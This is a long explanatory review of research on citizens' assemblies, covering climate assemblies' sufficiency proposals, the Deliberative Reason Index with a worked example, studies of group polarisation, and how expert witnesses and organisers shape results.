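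The researchers collected recommendations from ten national assemblies and one for the whole EU. One researcher read each assembly's report and decided which measures counted as sufficiency, and a second reread it and settled any differences with the first. Of 860 measures to cut emissions, 332 (39 per cent) involved sufficiency. Eight of the countries had also submitted a National Energy and Climate Plan, which each EU member must write to set out its policies to 2030. In those eight, sufficiency made up 240 of the assemblies' 596 measures (40 per cent) but only 66 of the 812 in the government plans (8 per cent). The assemblies' share was higher in every country. Assemblies also relied on regulation for about a third of their sufficiency policies, compared with 11 per cent in the plans, which made more use of taxes, subsidies and public spending.

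Some of the measures would change daily life a good deal.

| Assembly | Measure | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ban the marketing of unhealthy products and those that harm the climate | 94% |
| Germany | Require a ten-year guarantee on electrical appliances | 91% |
| Spain | Cut the working week to four days, partly to reduce commuting | 93% |
| Scotland | Charge people more tax the more often they fly | 78% |
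| Austria | Charge a higher price per unit to households that use more energy | 100% |

Average approval for sufficiency measures was 93 per cent, but this figure should be treated with some caution. The researchers left out measures that failed to win a majority, and some assemblies, including Austria's, worked by consensus, so nearly everything they recommended scored 100 per cent. Assemblies also approve most measures that reach a final vote, whatever the subject. Support can depend heavily on a measure's details. Spain's members overwhelmingly backed a working week of 30 to 32 hours, a few years after France's had rejected a 28-hour week with no loss of pay.

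The gap between 40 and 8 per cent is too large to dismiss, but it compares numbers of measures, not tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a ban on some advertisements counts as much as a national railway-building programme. The definition is also broad, including anything that encourages people to switch from cars to trains, which many governments would regard as ordinary transport policy. The researchers used the same definition for both sets of documents, so its breadth doesn't explain the gap. However, they knew which kind of document they were reading and describe sufficiency as an inevitable strategy, so it would be worth having other people repeat the coding without knowing where each measure came from.

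Part of the gap comes from the template that governments have to use for their national plans, which has sections on decarbonisation, efficiency, energy security, the energy market and research, but none on sufficiency, or consuming less. Governments' longer-term strategies are much freer in scope, but Lage and colleagues say that sufficiency is very rare in those too.

### Neglected values or neglected costs?

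Lage and colleagues favour the view that citizens were expressing values that officials leave out. Ministers worry about economic growth and re-election, and industries that sell cars or flights lobby them. Assembly members do not face re-election and attract less lobbying, so they can say that people should fly less. On this view, governments avoid such policies because they are afraid to propose them, not because informed citizens would reject them. French surveys of the general public in 2020 offer some support. More than 65 per cent of respondents approved of each measure the researchers asked about as a candidate for a referendum. Most of them had not attended any briefings, so the proposals were not just a product of the assembly's nine months with climate scientists.

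Members may also have liked these policies because they did not have to deal with the consequences, as Lage and colleagues acknowledge. Assemblies have less time and expertise than a ministry to work out side effects, and nobody will vote members out if a policy closes a factory. Someone can sincerely approve of a ten-year guarantee on washing machines without knowing how much it would add to the price. In France, the technical advisers estimated that the whole package would cost about €6 billion a year, but they looked in detail at only a few of the larger measures. The French organisers also did not consider views on climate when choosing members, who turned out to be more concerned about the environment than the population as a whole.

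The French members did consider political resistance. They dropped the carbon tax partly because of the anger it had caused, and opponents of the 28-hour week argued that the convention would lose its credibility by proposing it. Between 60 and 80 per cent of members voted against asking for a referendum on their technical measures. Some feared that the public would use it to vote for or against Macron. Others thought that people who had not been through the convention were not informed enough to decide, which is an awkward argument for a group whose authority comes from resembling the public. The public was doubtful too, as only 28 per cent of people surveyed in autumn 2020 were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues.

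Both explanations are probably true, but of different measures. Support for a frequent-flyer tax seems to be a judgment about fairness that would survive a better estimate of the costs, because most people rarely fly, while support for an expensive guarantee might not survive one. Researchers could test this by telling members the price of each measure and its likely effect on jobs, then asking them to vote again. Participants in America in One Room heard arguments against each proposal on a fixed list of climate measures and still moved towards doing more. This suggests that hearing about drawbacks does not by itself put people off, although most of those proposals concerned cleaner energy rather than lower consumption.

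### Global and standing assemblies

Climate change crosses borders, but a national assembly can only say what its own country should do. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world for online meetings, and presented their declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. A successor met between January and March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories spent 42 hours considering how to change the way people grow and eat food so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that, as part of the same effort, the organisers helped Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 summit in 2025, set up a separate track for citizens.

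The newer assembly had a narrower subject, but food for the whole world is still an enormous one to cover in 14 three-hour sessions. Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports in *Climate and food from a global perspective* that members worked in groups based on time zones. This was presumably unavoidable, but it means that a farmer in Peru and an office worker in India would rarely have sat in the same small group, even though disagreements between such people are a large part of what makes the question difficult. The list of 22 calls to action shows what members agreed to ask for, but not how much they learned or what they would give up.

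Standing assemblies deal with the breadth of climate policy by spreading it over several years. The Brussels region has had one since 2023, in which a new group of residents takes up one part of climate policy each round. Elstub and colleagues note that in the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens picks the subjects for separate assemblies. There is little evidence yet on whether members of standing assemblies learn more or judge better, though they should have time to study their subject properly. The problem of coordination remains, because if one group decides on housing this year and another on transport next year, the first will have disbanded by the time a conflict appears.

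### Sharing burdens and adding up effects

Climate assemblies have done best at deciding how to share the burden. Most of the French assembly's proposals gave extra help or exemptions to people on low incomes, and members revised their measures to avoid harming France's overseas territories. They also supported 75 of 78 ways of raising money, including a higher tax rate on household incomes above €250,000. Nobody checked systematically who would gain and lose, so members may have got some of this wrong. But people don't need a climate model to judge that a rural nurse who has to drive to work deserves more protection than somebody who flies every month, and some members knew such lives at first hand.

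Assemblies did much worse when the answer depended on calculation. *Reimagining the making of climate law and policy in citizens assemblies*, a legal study of the Irish, French and UK assemblies, suggests that they have difficulty giving an integrated response to climate change. Demski and colleagues also found that the French and UK assemblies struggled with larger questions about how society and the economy work. More weekends of discussion might have helped with these problems, but the French members could not have worked out by discussion alone whether 149 measures added up to a 40 per cent cut in emissions.

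Members could let specialists do the calculations and still make the decision themselves. Experts might draw up several complete packages that each meet the target, and let members choose between them. The UK scenarios were a step in this direction, though some members resented having to choose from other people's ideas. Alternatively, members could write their own package, send it to modellers, and revise it after seeing the total emissions and costs. If the package fell short, they would have to decide whether to accept heavier burdens or miss the target, a value judgment that the French members never had to make. Members would be relying on a model they could not check, as most ministers do, and the process would take longer.

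## How is a group's reasoning measured, and what does complexity do to it?

The French climate convention's report shows what its members recommended, but not how well they reasoned. To compare the reasoning of different groups, researchers need a measure that works for any subject and does not depend on whether they like the conclusion. Neither how far members changed their minds nor how well they behaved towards one another is a good enough measure.

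### Changed minds and good manners

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) rejects opinion change as a measure of a group's reasoning. A like-minded group can talk itself into a more extreme version of what it already believed, and a before-and-after survey would record a large shift.

The best-known measure of behaviour is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published in 2003. Coders read a transcript and score each contribution on whether the speaker gives reasons, appeals to the common good, respects other people and their arguments, and looks for common ground. The work is slow, but AI can now do it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a language model scored every relevant message on seven such dimensions.

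A speaker can score well on the index while being wrong or insincere. Bächtiger, who helped create the index, and his co-authors Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list argument quality and the speaker's sincerity among its blind spots. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which groups of five AI agents discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies in 1,980 runs. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones on procedure, but their reasoning improved only slightly on the measure described below, and least on ethically contested questions. The gap between procedure and reasoning is probably smaller for people, because language models may be unusually good at sounding reasonable. But Flechtner also cites studies of human groups that were respectful and well run without reasoning any better afterwards.

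Another approach is to score cognitive complexity, the psychologists' term for how many sides of a question a speaker recognises and connects. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* compared the citizens' assembly with a parliamentary committee in the Irish debate on abortion, and found that the assembly's members had the more complex grasp of the subject. Cognitive complexity is closer to reasoning than politeness is, but someone can see every side of a question and still choose an option that doesn't fit what they believe.

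### The Deliberative Reason Index

In 2006, the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed a different standard, metaconsensus, which means that members agree on what the issue is about but not necessarily on what to do. Flechtner's master's thesis, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), sets out its three parts: members accept the same values as legitimate, the same beliefs as credible and the same options as worth considering.

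If a group shares an understanding of this kind, any two members should agree about what to do roughly as much as they agree about the issue itself. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely a group fits this pattern.

Researchers first collect 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, from interviews and public debate. The statements mix facts with values. Before deliberating and again afterwards, each member privately sorts them from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranks a small set of options, usually fewer than ten.

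For example, a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland considered the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the World Heritage-listed Daintree rainforest. One statement was that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs below, another that everyone in Queensland was better off for having such a road, and another that the future would take care of itself. Jurors ranked five options: close the road and restore the land, leave it as it was for four-wheel-drive vehicles, stabilise the worst spots, upgrade it to a dirt road for ordinary cars, or seal it with bitumen.

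Researchers then take every possible pair of members and calculate two correlations. One, r, shows how similarly the two people sorted the considerations, and the other, q, shows how similarly they ranked the options. Both are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two people put everything in the same order, −1 when their orders are exactly opposite, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Flechtner's formula for the group's score amounts to

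DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |r − q| over all pairs)

The score is 1 if r equals q for every pair, 0 if they differ by half a point on average, and −1 if they differ by a full point. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same calculation geometrically. They plot each pair as a dot, with r on one axis and q on the other, and measure how far the dots lie from the line r = q.

### A worked example

Suppose the jury had only three members, Asha, Ben and Carla, who ranked five of the statements and all five options. In the table, 1 means "agree most" for a statement and "like best" for an option. Only Ben changes any answer, so his column shows how he ranked the options before and after deliberation.

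| Item | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: erosion from the track is damaging the reefs | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Statement: World Heritage areas should have no development | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Statement: the track gives quick access to remote areas | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Statement: the track's most important use is tourism | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Statement: bitumen would be good for the environment | 5 | 5 | 2 |
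| Option: close the road | 1 | 2, then 1 | 5 |
| Option: leave it as it is | 2 | 3, then 2 | 4 |
| Option: stabilise the worst spots | 3 | 4, then 3 | 3 |
| Option: upgrade the dirt road | 4 | 5, then 4 | 2 |
| Option: seal it with bitumen | 5 | 1, then 5 | 1 |

Ben has nearly the same worries as Asha, but he initially ranks bitumen first because most people in his town do. During the discussion he notices that his own worries count against bitumen more than any other option, and he moves it to last place.

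With five items, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Asha and Ben differ by one place on each of two statements, so r = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. At the start they differ by one place on each of four options and by four places on bitumen, so q = 1 − 20/20 = 0.

| Pair | r | q before | Gap before | q after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha and Ben | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
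| Asha and Carla | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

The average gap falls from 0.6 to 0.27, so the DRI rises from −0.2 to 0.47. Yet the three members agree no more than before, since the average of q is −0.33 both times. Ben has moved towards Asha and away from Carla, and the group's disagreement now follows from what its members believe.

The real jury of 12 rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberation, jurors agreed much more about the considerations than about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by campaigners on both sides, which had split people with similar concerns. Unlike the invented group, the real jurors largely agreed on what to do by the end. Goodin and Niemeyer traced most of the change in this same jury to the information phase, so we can't conclude that discussion caused the rise.

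### Single-peaked preferences

Ben's first ranking was also odd. The options range from no road at all to a fully sealed one, and he liked the two extremes best. Economists call a person's preferences single-peaked when the person has one favourite point on such a range and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Asha's and Carla's rankings were single-peaked throughout, while Ben's became so only after deliberation.

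This matters because majority voting can otherwise fail to produce an option that beats all the others. Suppose one voter prefers closing the road to leaving it, and leaving it to sealing it. A second prefers leaving it, then sealing, then closing. A third prefers sealing, then closing, then leaving. Closing beats leaving by two votes to one, leaving beats sealing, and sealing beats closing, so the result depends on which vote comes last. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, this cannot happen, because the middle voter's favourite option beats every alternative.

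Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that deliberative polls move participants' preferences closer to being single-peaked. The effect was larger among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively and on issues that had received little public attention, where learning was also greater in New Haven. This is evidence for one kind of metaconsensus, because people whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line agree on what the choice is about, even if they prefer opposite ends of that line.

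The result is less useful for complex questions. Options for a road can be ordered from less to more developed, but the French convention's 149 climate proposals can't be arranged along a single line. Participants might also agree on a line because the briefing arranged the options that way, in which case they have learned the organisers' framing of the issue instead of developing their own.

### Nineteen forums

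Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 forums, on subjects including a bridge, energy, genome editing, climate change and biobanks, which store human tissue for research. Members of the public took part in 17 of the forums, and stakeholders (people with a direct interest in the issue) took part in the other two. The analysis covers 387 of the 722 participants.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Taking part raised a participant's score by an average of 0.11, from about 0.32. Participants' age, sex and education made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for lay deliberation, since one might have expected a measure of reasoning to favour graduates.

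Two control groups filled in the surveys without deliberating. In Uppsala, Sweden, the controls' score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the scores of two groups that deliberated rose by 0.19 and 0.24. The other control group was for an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, one of the more technical subjects. The jurors' score rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while the controls' score went from 0.43 to 0.45. The jurors therefore ended up reasoning about as consistently as the controls, and part of their gain could be regression to the mean after an unusually low start.

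### What complexity does

Niemeyer and colleagues rated the complexity of each forum's task from 1 to 4, combining the breadth of the remit, the amount of technical or scientific content, and the geographical scale from local to international. The bridge scored 1, genome editing 3, and a forum on climate change 3.5. The researchers expected complexity to weaken reasoning, because a complex issue gives members more considerations to weigh and more ways to understand it differently from one another.

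On its own, complexity had no detectable effect. It mattered only in combination with how much the organisers invested in group building and how much influence on policy the forum expected to have. The authors scored both from 1 to 5. According to their regression, the effect on the DRI of one extra point of complexity is

0.209 − 0.127 × (expected impact) + 0.061 × (group building)

A forum that directly advises decision-makers scores 4 for expected impact. If its members barely meet before the briefings start, it scores 1 for group building, and each extra point of complexity lowers the DRI by 0.24. If members work out their own rules for the discussion, the group-building score is 4 and the loss per point is less than 0.06, falling to zero at a group-building score of 5.

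Group building could plausibly help in several ways. Members who trust each other needn't waste effort suspecting one another's motives, and people tend to keep rules they wrote themselves. Group members may also find it easier to divide up a complex subject, with different people judging whether different experts are credible.

The regression uses scores from both before and after deliberation, so a simpler check is to average the gains that Niemeyer and colleagues list for each forum.

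| Group-building level | What happens at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or nothing | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2 | Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| 3 | Organisers explain the norms of discussion | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4 | Members work out their own norms | 10 | +0.20 |
| 5 | As level 4, plus training such as mindfulness | 1 | +0.24 |

The pattern supports the paper's main conclusion. But organisers who put more effort into group building may also run better forums in other ways, and only Uppsala offers a close comparison. The Uppsala group that did the most group building gained just 0.05 more than the group that had only a briefing.

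Complexity looks less important on the same check. The seven forums that scored 2 or below for complexity gained 0.18 on average, compared with 0.12 for the 12 that scored 3 or above. Without the Queensland road jury, whose rise was by far the largest, the simpler forums also averaged 0.12. Among the 12 complex forums, the nine at group-building level 4 gained 0.16 on average and the other three gained almost nothing. So the evidence that complexity is harmful without group building comes largely from three forums. That is a good reason to spend the first morning on group building, which takes little time, but it is too little evidence to establish how complexity affects reasoning.

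### Does influence make reasoning worse?

Many practitioners think that members take their task more seriously when a government has promised to listen. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect the opposite for complex questions, because people who expect to affect the decision may start arguing to win. They point to British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, where members came under pressure towards the end to join a consensus that would impress voters. This pressure could help explain why only seven members voted against recommending STV, a day after 31 had preferred the other system.

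Their regression supports the suspicion, but it also implies, strangely, that each extra point of complexity raises the DRI by 0.33 in a forum held purely for research with group building at level 4. This probably reflects the only two research forums in the sample. Both had complex subjects, and their members scored 0.53 before deliberation began, higher than any other group, so deliberation did not produce that consistency.

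Comparing gains is more informative. Among the nine complex forums with good group building, the four advisory ones gained 0.11 on average and the five with less influence gained 0.20. One of the advisory forums consisted of stakeholders. Without it, the advisory average rises to 0.17 and the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03.

The paper's other example comes from the climate change forum. The firmest climate sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were present, then left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning then improved. The paper rates this forum as having no impact on policy, so it is an awkward example of how policy impact affects reasoning. The example also shows that a group's score on the index can rise because dissenters walk out, which is a problem because few people would count that as better deliberation.

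### Votes and stakeholders

*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) added three Swiss forums on climate protection, bringing the total to 22 forums and 427 people. The mean effect was 0.89, so the average gain was about nine-tenths of the typical spread between members' scores, which is large by the usual conventions in social science. The DRI rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one. The changes in the other seven were small enough to be due to chance.

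To explain the variation, Veri and Niemeyer looked for combinations of features that consistently went with strong or weak gains. Lay citizens made strong gains under two combinations. One was a simple issue, such as the bridge, on which the forum had real influence. The other was a longer forum with thorough group building, no vote and little influence on policy. Gains were weak or absent when stakeholders had a large say in the decision, and in short forums with a vote, little influence and no group building.

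The authors think that voting encourages people to fall back on positions they already hold. In the Italian municipality of Valsamoggia, the organisers improvised a vote in a short forum, and members began defending fixed positions. But no forum in the sample combined voting with thorough group building, so the harm could come from the lack of group building instead. The finding is also weak evidence about assemblies like Ireland's, whose members voted after several weekends of work.

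Only two of the forums consisted of stakeholders, but each had a lay counterpart on the same subject. In the forums on biobanks in Western Australia, the citizens gained 0.29, while the stakeholders, who included members of support groups for genetic conditions, lost 0.07. In the forums on managing forests in New Mexico, the citizens gained 0.13 and the stakeholders 0.08. Each group had just 10 to 16 people, so these differences are only suggestive. They fit the idea that people with less at stake find it easier to reconsider, which is one argument for choosing members by lottery.

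Veri and Niemeyer also conclude that complexity does not consistently explain high or low scores, because scores varied so much among the complex forums. This conclusion is more cautious than the earlier study's, and the simple averages support it.

### What a high score can hide

A group can score high on the DRI while believing something false. Suppose a witness had wrongly convinced every juror in Queensland that bitumen would save the reefs. Jurors would then rank bitumen higher the more they cared about the reefs, and this consistency would produce a high DRI. The index doesn't measure whether beliefs are true, so it needs to be paired with a test of knowledge.

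Consistency can also come from party loyalty. If a group were split into two camps, and each repeated its party's line on every statement and option, r and q would both be 1 within a camp and might both be −1 between camps. The DRI would then be a perfect 1, even though no one had reasoned about the issue. The road jury's low starting score shows that partisan campaigning can reduce consistency, but a group that reliably followed party lines would score higher than most citizens' juries.

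Niemeyer and colleagues consider whether conformity might explain the gains, since members who adopted both the majority's preferences and its reasons would raise the score. They reply that members answer in private, and that r and q also moved closer together for pairs who still disagreed. This is a fair answer to the concern that everyone gave in to the majority, but it doesn't rule out conformity within each side.

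The researchers also test whether a forum's gain is significant using individual scores, each based on the pairs that include that member. In the worked example, Asha's score rises from −0.2 to 0.6 and Carla's from 0.1 to 0.3, although neither changed an answer. Because one person's change of mind can look like improvement by three people, gains will too easily appear significant in tests that treat members as independent.

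Even random answers can earn a positive score, because two correlations close to zero are also close to each other. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) simulated random answers and found that they scored about 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. However, Veri's simulations correlated statements with options across respondents instead of comparing pairs of people. When pairs are compared, group size doesn't affect the expected score, but the number of options does. With 30 statements, random answers would average about 0.1 if there were five options and about 0.4 if there were ten. A score of 0.4 may therefore be well above chance in one forum and no better than chance in another, so comparisons are safest between groups that used the same survey.

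Veri proposes giving less weight to pairs whose correlations are both small. This correction hardly changed the results for five Swiss forums. In Winterthur, the DRI rose from 0.22 to 0.54 under the old formula and to 0.52 under the new one. The forum on health costs barely improved under either formula. Umbelino and Veri (2026) offer a more direct safeguard in *deliberr*, a free software package. The package shuffles the links between members' considerations and preferences thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data score as well as the real group.

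The choice of statements matters too. If the survey leaves out something that members care about, two people may rank the options differently for a good reason that the researchers can't see, and the group will look inconsistent. To reduce this risk, Flechtner's thesis used AI to draw statements from a large collection of news articles, but somebody still has to decide which statements to keep.

Most of this evidence comes from a few connected researchers. Niemeyer and Veri devised the index and wrote both of the large studies, and Veri was the first examiner of Flechtner's thesis. They have published their data and code, so others can check the calculations, but no independent team has yet repeated the main findings with new forums and its own surveys.

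The forums also cover a limited range. All 19 in the first study took place in Western countries, and none lasted more than four days, so they provide little evidence about assemblies that meet for months. None scored above 3.5 for complexity. Even a score of 4 describes a broad, highly technical question of international scope, such as climate policy, on which members can still consult specialists who understand much of the subject. The scale does not cover questions for which no such specialists exist.

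## How far do the group, the experts and the organisers steer the result?

A group can score well on the Deliberative Reason Index even if a witness has misled all its members. Finding out whether anyone steered a result means looking separately at the members, the witnesses and the organisers. Researchers know far more about how members influence one another than about how witnesses or organisers influence them.

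### Do groups talk themselves into extremes?

According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's law of group polarisation, people who discuss an issue together tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. Ten people who were mildly against a new nuclear reactor, for example, would tend to be strongly against it after discussing it. Polarisation in this sense happens within a single group, whereas in everyday politics it means that two camps move apart.

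Sunstein gives two reasons for this. One is the supply of arguments. If seven of the ten people at a table oppose the reactor, most of the arguments will be against it, so members hear more new reasons to oppose it than to support it, even if everyone is honest and open-minded. The other is reputation. People like others to think well of them, so once they see which way the group leans, they adjust their positions to match it or go slightly further.

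If mini-publics worked like this, their results would depend on who happened to sit together. Two groups drawn from the same population, one slightly for the reactor and one slightly against, would end up further apart after hearing the same witnesses.

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in 21 deliberative polls, of which eleven were in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in the EU, China, Australia and Bulgaria. They counted each small group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601.

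The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three kinds of change. Homogenisation is a fall in the spread of a group's opinions, calculated as the standard deviation before discussion minus the standard deviation after it. Polarisation is movement of the group's average towards the end of the scale it started nearer to. Domination is movement of the group's average towards the starting average of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better paid.

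For example, a group whose average goes from 0.60 to 0.70 scores 0.10 for polarisation, and one whose average goes from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.15. If the men in the first group had started at 0.65, that group would also score 0.10 for domination by men, even if the women had done all the talking, because the measure is based only on changes in opinion.

| Measure | Average score | Cases with a score above zero |
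|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | +0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by the better paid | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by members with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These effects are very small. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, one person moving from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9 would homogenise opinion slightly more than happened in the average case. Groups became more moderate slightly more often than more extreme. Better-educated members moved further towards the starting views of the less educated than the less educated moved towards theirs, although regression to the mean would produce some of this convergence.

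People did change their minds, despite the low scores. On a typical issue, a group's average moved by about 9 per cent of the scale, but groups moved in different directions, so the shifts largely cancelled out. This is reassuring for a deliberative poll, which divides its members among a dozen or more tables, but less so for a citizens' jury, which has only one table and so no others to offset its drift.

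Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mostly weighing the arguments instead of following one another. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit some kinds of steering from outside the group. If a slanted briefing pushed every table the same way, it would count as polarisation at tables already leaning that way and as moderation at the others, and the two could balance out over more than a hundred issues. The study is good evidence that Sunstein's law does not hold in deliberative polls, but it does not test whether experts or organisers steered them. Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, co-wrote the study, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

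### Formats that ask for agreement

Formats other than deliberative polls may be more vulnerable to group influence. Luskin and colleagues point out that a deliberative poll does not ask its members to decide anything together. A Danish consensus panel has to agree on a report, so its members' stated views are bound to converge. Moderators of deliberative polls also discourage members from saying which policy they favour and take no shows of hands, so members have less to conform to. Random selection and random seating make it less likely that a table starts with arguments from only one side.

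These explanations are plausible, but the researchers compared deliberative polls only with one another, so they could not show that removing any of these features would do harm. They acknowledge that showing this would take experiments, and that few exist. In a 2012 experiment, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker varied the decision rule and the number of women in small discussion groups. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men when the group decided by majority, but the gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous. The need to agree probably encourages conformity, but it may also make a group listen to people it could otherwise outvote.

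Panels that write a joint report don't always polarise either. Most members of the six American panels on human enhancement started out favourable to the technologies, so by Sunstein's law they should have become keener. But according to NC State University, they became "more worried and cautious". Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb, who ran the study, had proposed in 2006 that a careful structure could prevent polarisation, and the result is consistent with that. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the structure was the reason, and the reported figures combine all six panels, so they might not reveal polarisation in one or two.

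### Who chooses the witnesses?

Members who barely influence one another may still all follow the same expert, as the Danish panel on environmental economics may have followed the sociologist.

Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied how witnesses affected three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. The juries had 47 members in total and met in three towns in the autumn and winter of 2013–14. One town had a wind farm nearby, one had a proposal for a wind farm, and one had neither. On the first Saturday, each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against and one meant to be neutral. Two or three weeks later, the jurors met again to deliberate without the witnesses. The researchers interviewed all seven witnesses and compared the project with nine others on environmental subjects.

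Ways of choosing witnesses differ in how much control they give the members. Members have the least control when the body that commissioned the mini-public recommends the witnesses, and the most when they decide for themselves whom to approach. In between, an oversight panel may recommend witnesses, or members may set the criteria or pick from a list of people who have agreed to appear.

This ranking rests on democratic principle, since nobody has shown that members with more control reach better judgments. In practice, members who are new to a subject may not know what they need to find out or who could tell them, and they may choose witnesses who share their existing views.

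The Scottish project did not rank high. A stewarding board listed candidate witnesses, and the organisers approached 25 people to secure seven. One of the seven was a member of the board, because the organisers could find nobody else. They invited several women, but none could attend, so every witness was a man. The project covered expenses but paid no fees, and most people who declined said they had no time. Those who gave up their Saturdays probably cared strongly about wind farms, which helps explain why neutral witnesses are so hard to recruit. The selection therefore depended heavily on who was free and willing, though nobody set out to bias it.

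*Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, a 2022 research brief, reports similar gaps in later practice. It found no targets for diversity among experts and no detailed public account of how organisers choose the experts or the people who oversee them. These gaps are strange, given how carefully organisers match the members to the population.

Longer projects can give members more say in choosing witnesses. In 2016, a jury of 50 people in South Australia considered the nuclear fuel industry and picked its witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. For a second, larger jury, a group of stakeholders suggested 160 candidates and the jurors added another 40. Organisers would find it hard to keep an awkward expert out of a process like this, though a majority of jurors still could.

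### Whom do members believe?

The Scottish organisers asked the neutral witness to explain the background as a teacher might, and the other witnesses to argue from their own positions. But at least three of the seven witnesses thought their job was to educate the jurors. Jurors found the neutral witness helpful but questioned his neutrality, and one complaint was that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". Campaigners in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Reviews have raised the same doubts about neutral witnesses.

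The complaint was reasonable, because a supposedly neutral witness can have more influence than an advocate. Jurors know to be wary when an employee of a wind company praises wind farms, and the next speaker will point out what the employee left out. A background speaker has no opponent to point out omissions, and also decides which issues count as background. Two witnesses who openly disagree may be safer than one who appears to have no position. Roberts and colleagues cite Fishkin's observation that people feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they find that the experts disagree.

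The witnesses all considered their own evidence sound and doubted what others had presented. They feared that jurors would believe whoever had the most charisma, and one thought it unfair to put volunteers up against companies that could afford slick presentations. All of them disliked the two-sided format, mostly because there are more than two positions on wind farms. Four doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available.

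The project's researchers gave a more encouraging account. They found that jurors mostly asked questions to establish facts and clear up things they had not understood, and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed when they deliberated. That is sensible, because disagreements about values and disagreements about measurements call for different responses. However, nobody recorded which witness changed whose mind. Roberts had also co-written the project's report, so this was not an outsider's assessment.

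Two organisers sat in with the jurors on the second Saturday as "information officers". They answered questions about the evidence using the handbook and the witnesses' presentations, and sometimes challenged a group that had agreed too easily. This probably made the discussion more accurate, but it also gave two people considerable influence just as jurors were making up their minds. The organisers had less control over the witnesses, none of whom sent their slides in advance when asked.

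Elstub, Drury and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative quality and expertise*, analysed the arguments in the same three juries. Some forms of argument improved the quality of deliberation and others reduced it. The deliberations differed from town to town even though some witnesses appeared in more than one, which suggests that local experience also shaped the discussion. The study does not show how much the juries' conclusions would have changed with different witnesses.

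### How the question limits the answer

Organisers influence the result before any witness speaks. In British Columbia, a staff ruling on the number of seats probably made the single transferable vote more attractive, and the French climate convention's five topics largely left out nuclear power. The timetable also matters. Roberts and colleagues discuss a 2007 climate summit in England, held to inform the environment ministry's work. The government's speaker had 20 minutes, while speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each, and no one presented an opposing case.

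Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of two panels and describe in detail, in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, how organisers narrowed the discussion. The European Commission convened the first panel in 2023, bringing together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds (simulated environments that people enter through a screen or headset). The Belgian government convened the second in 2024, with 60 people discussing AI. The consultancy Missions Publiques organised both with various partners.

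The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Members could propose conditions, but the question presupposed that someone should build these worlds. The first benefit described in the briefing was trying on clothes while shopping online. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed a promotional film about the company's use of the technology without inviting a critic to respond.

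Members also had trouble getting answers. They submitted questions to a committee of experts during the first weekend, but the committee replied only at the end, after the groups had begun work on their recommendations. An improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers to the same questions. At the last weekend, one member still had to ask what the metaverse was. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

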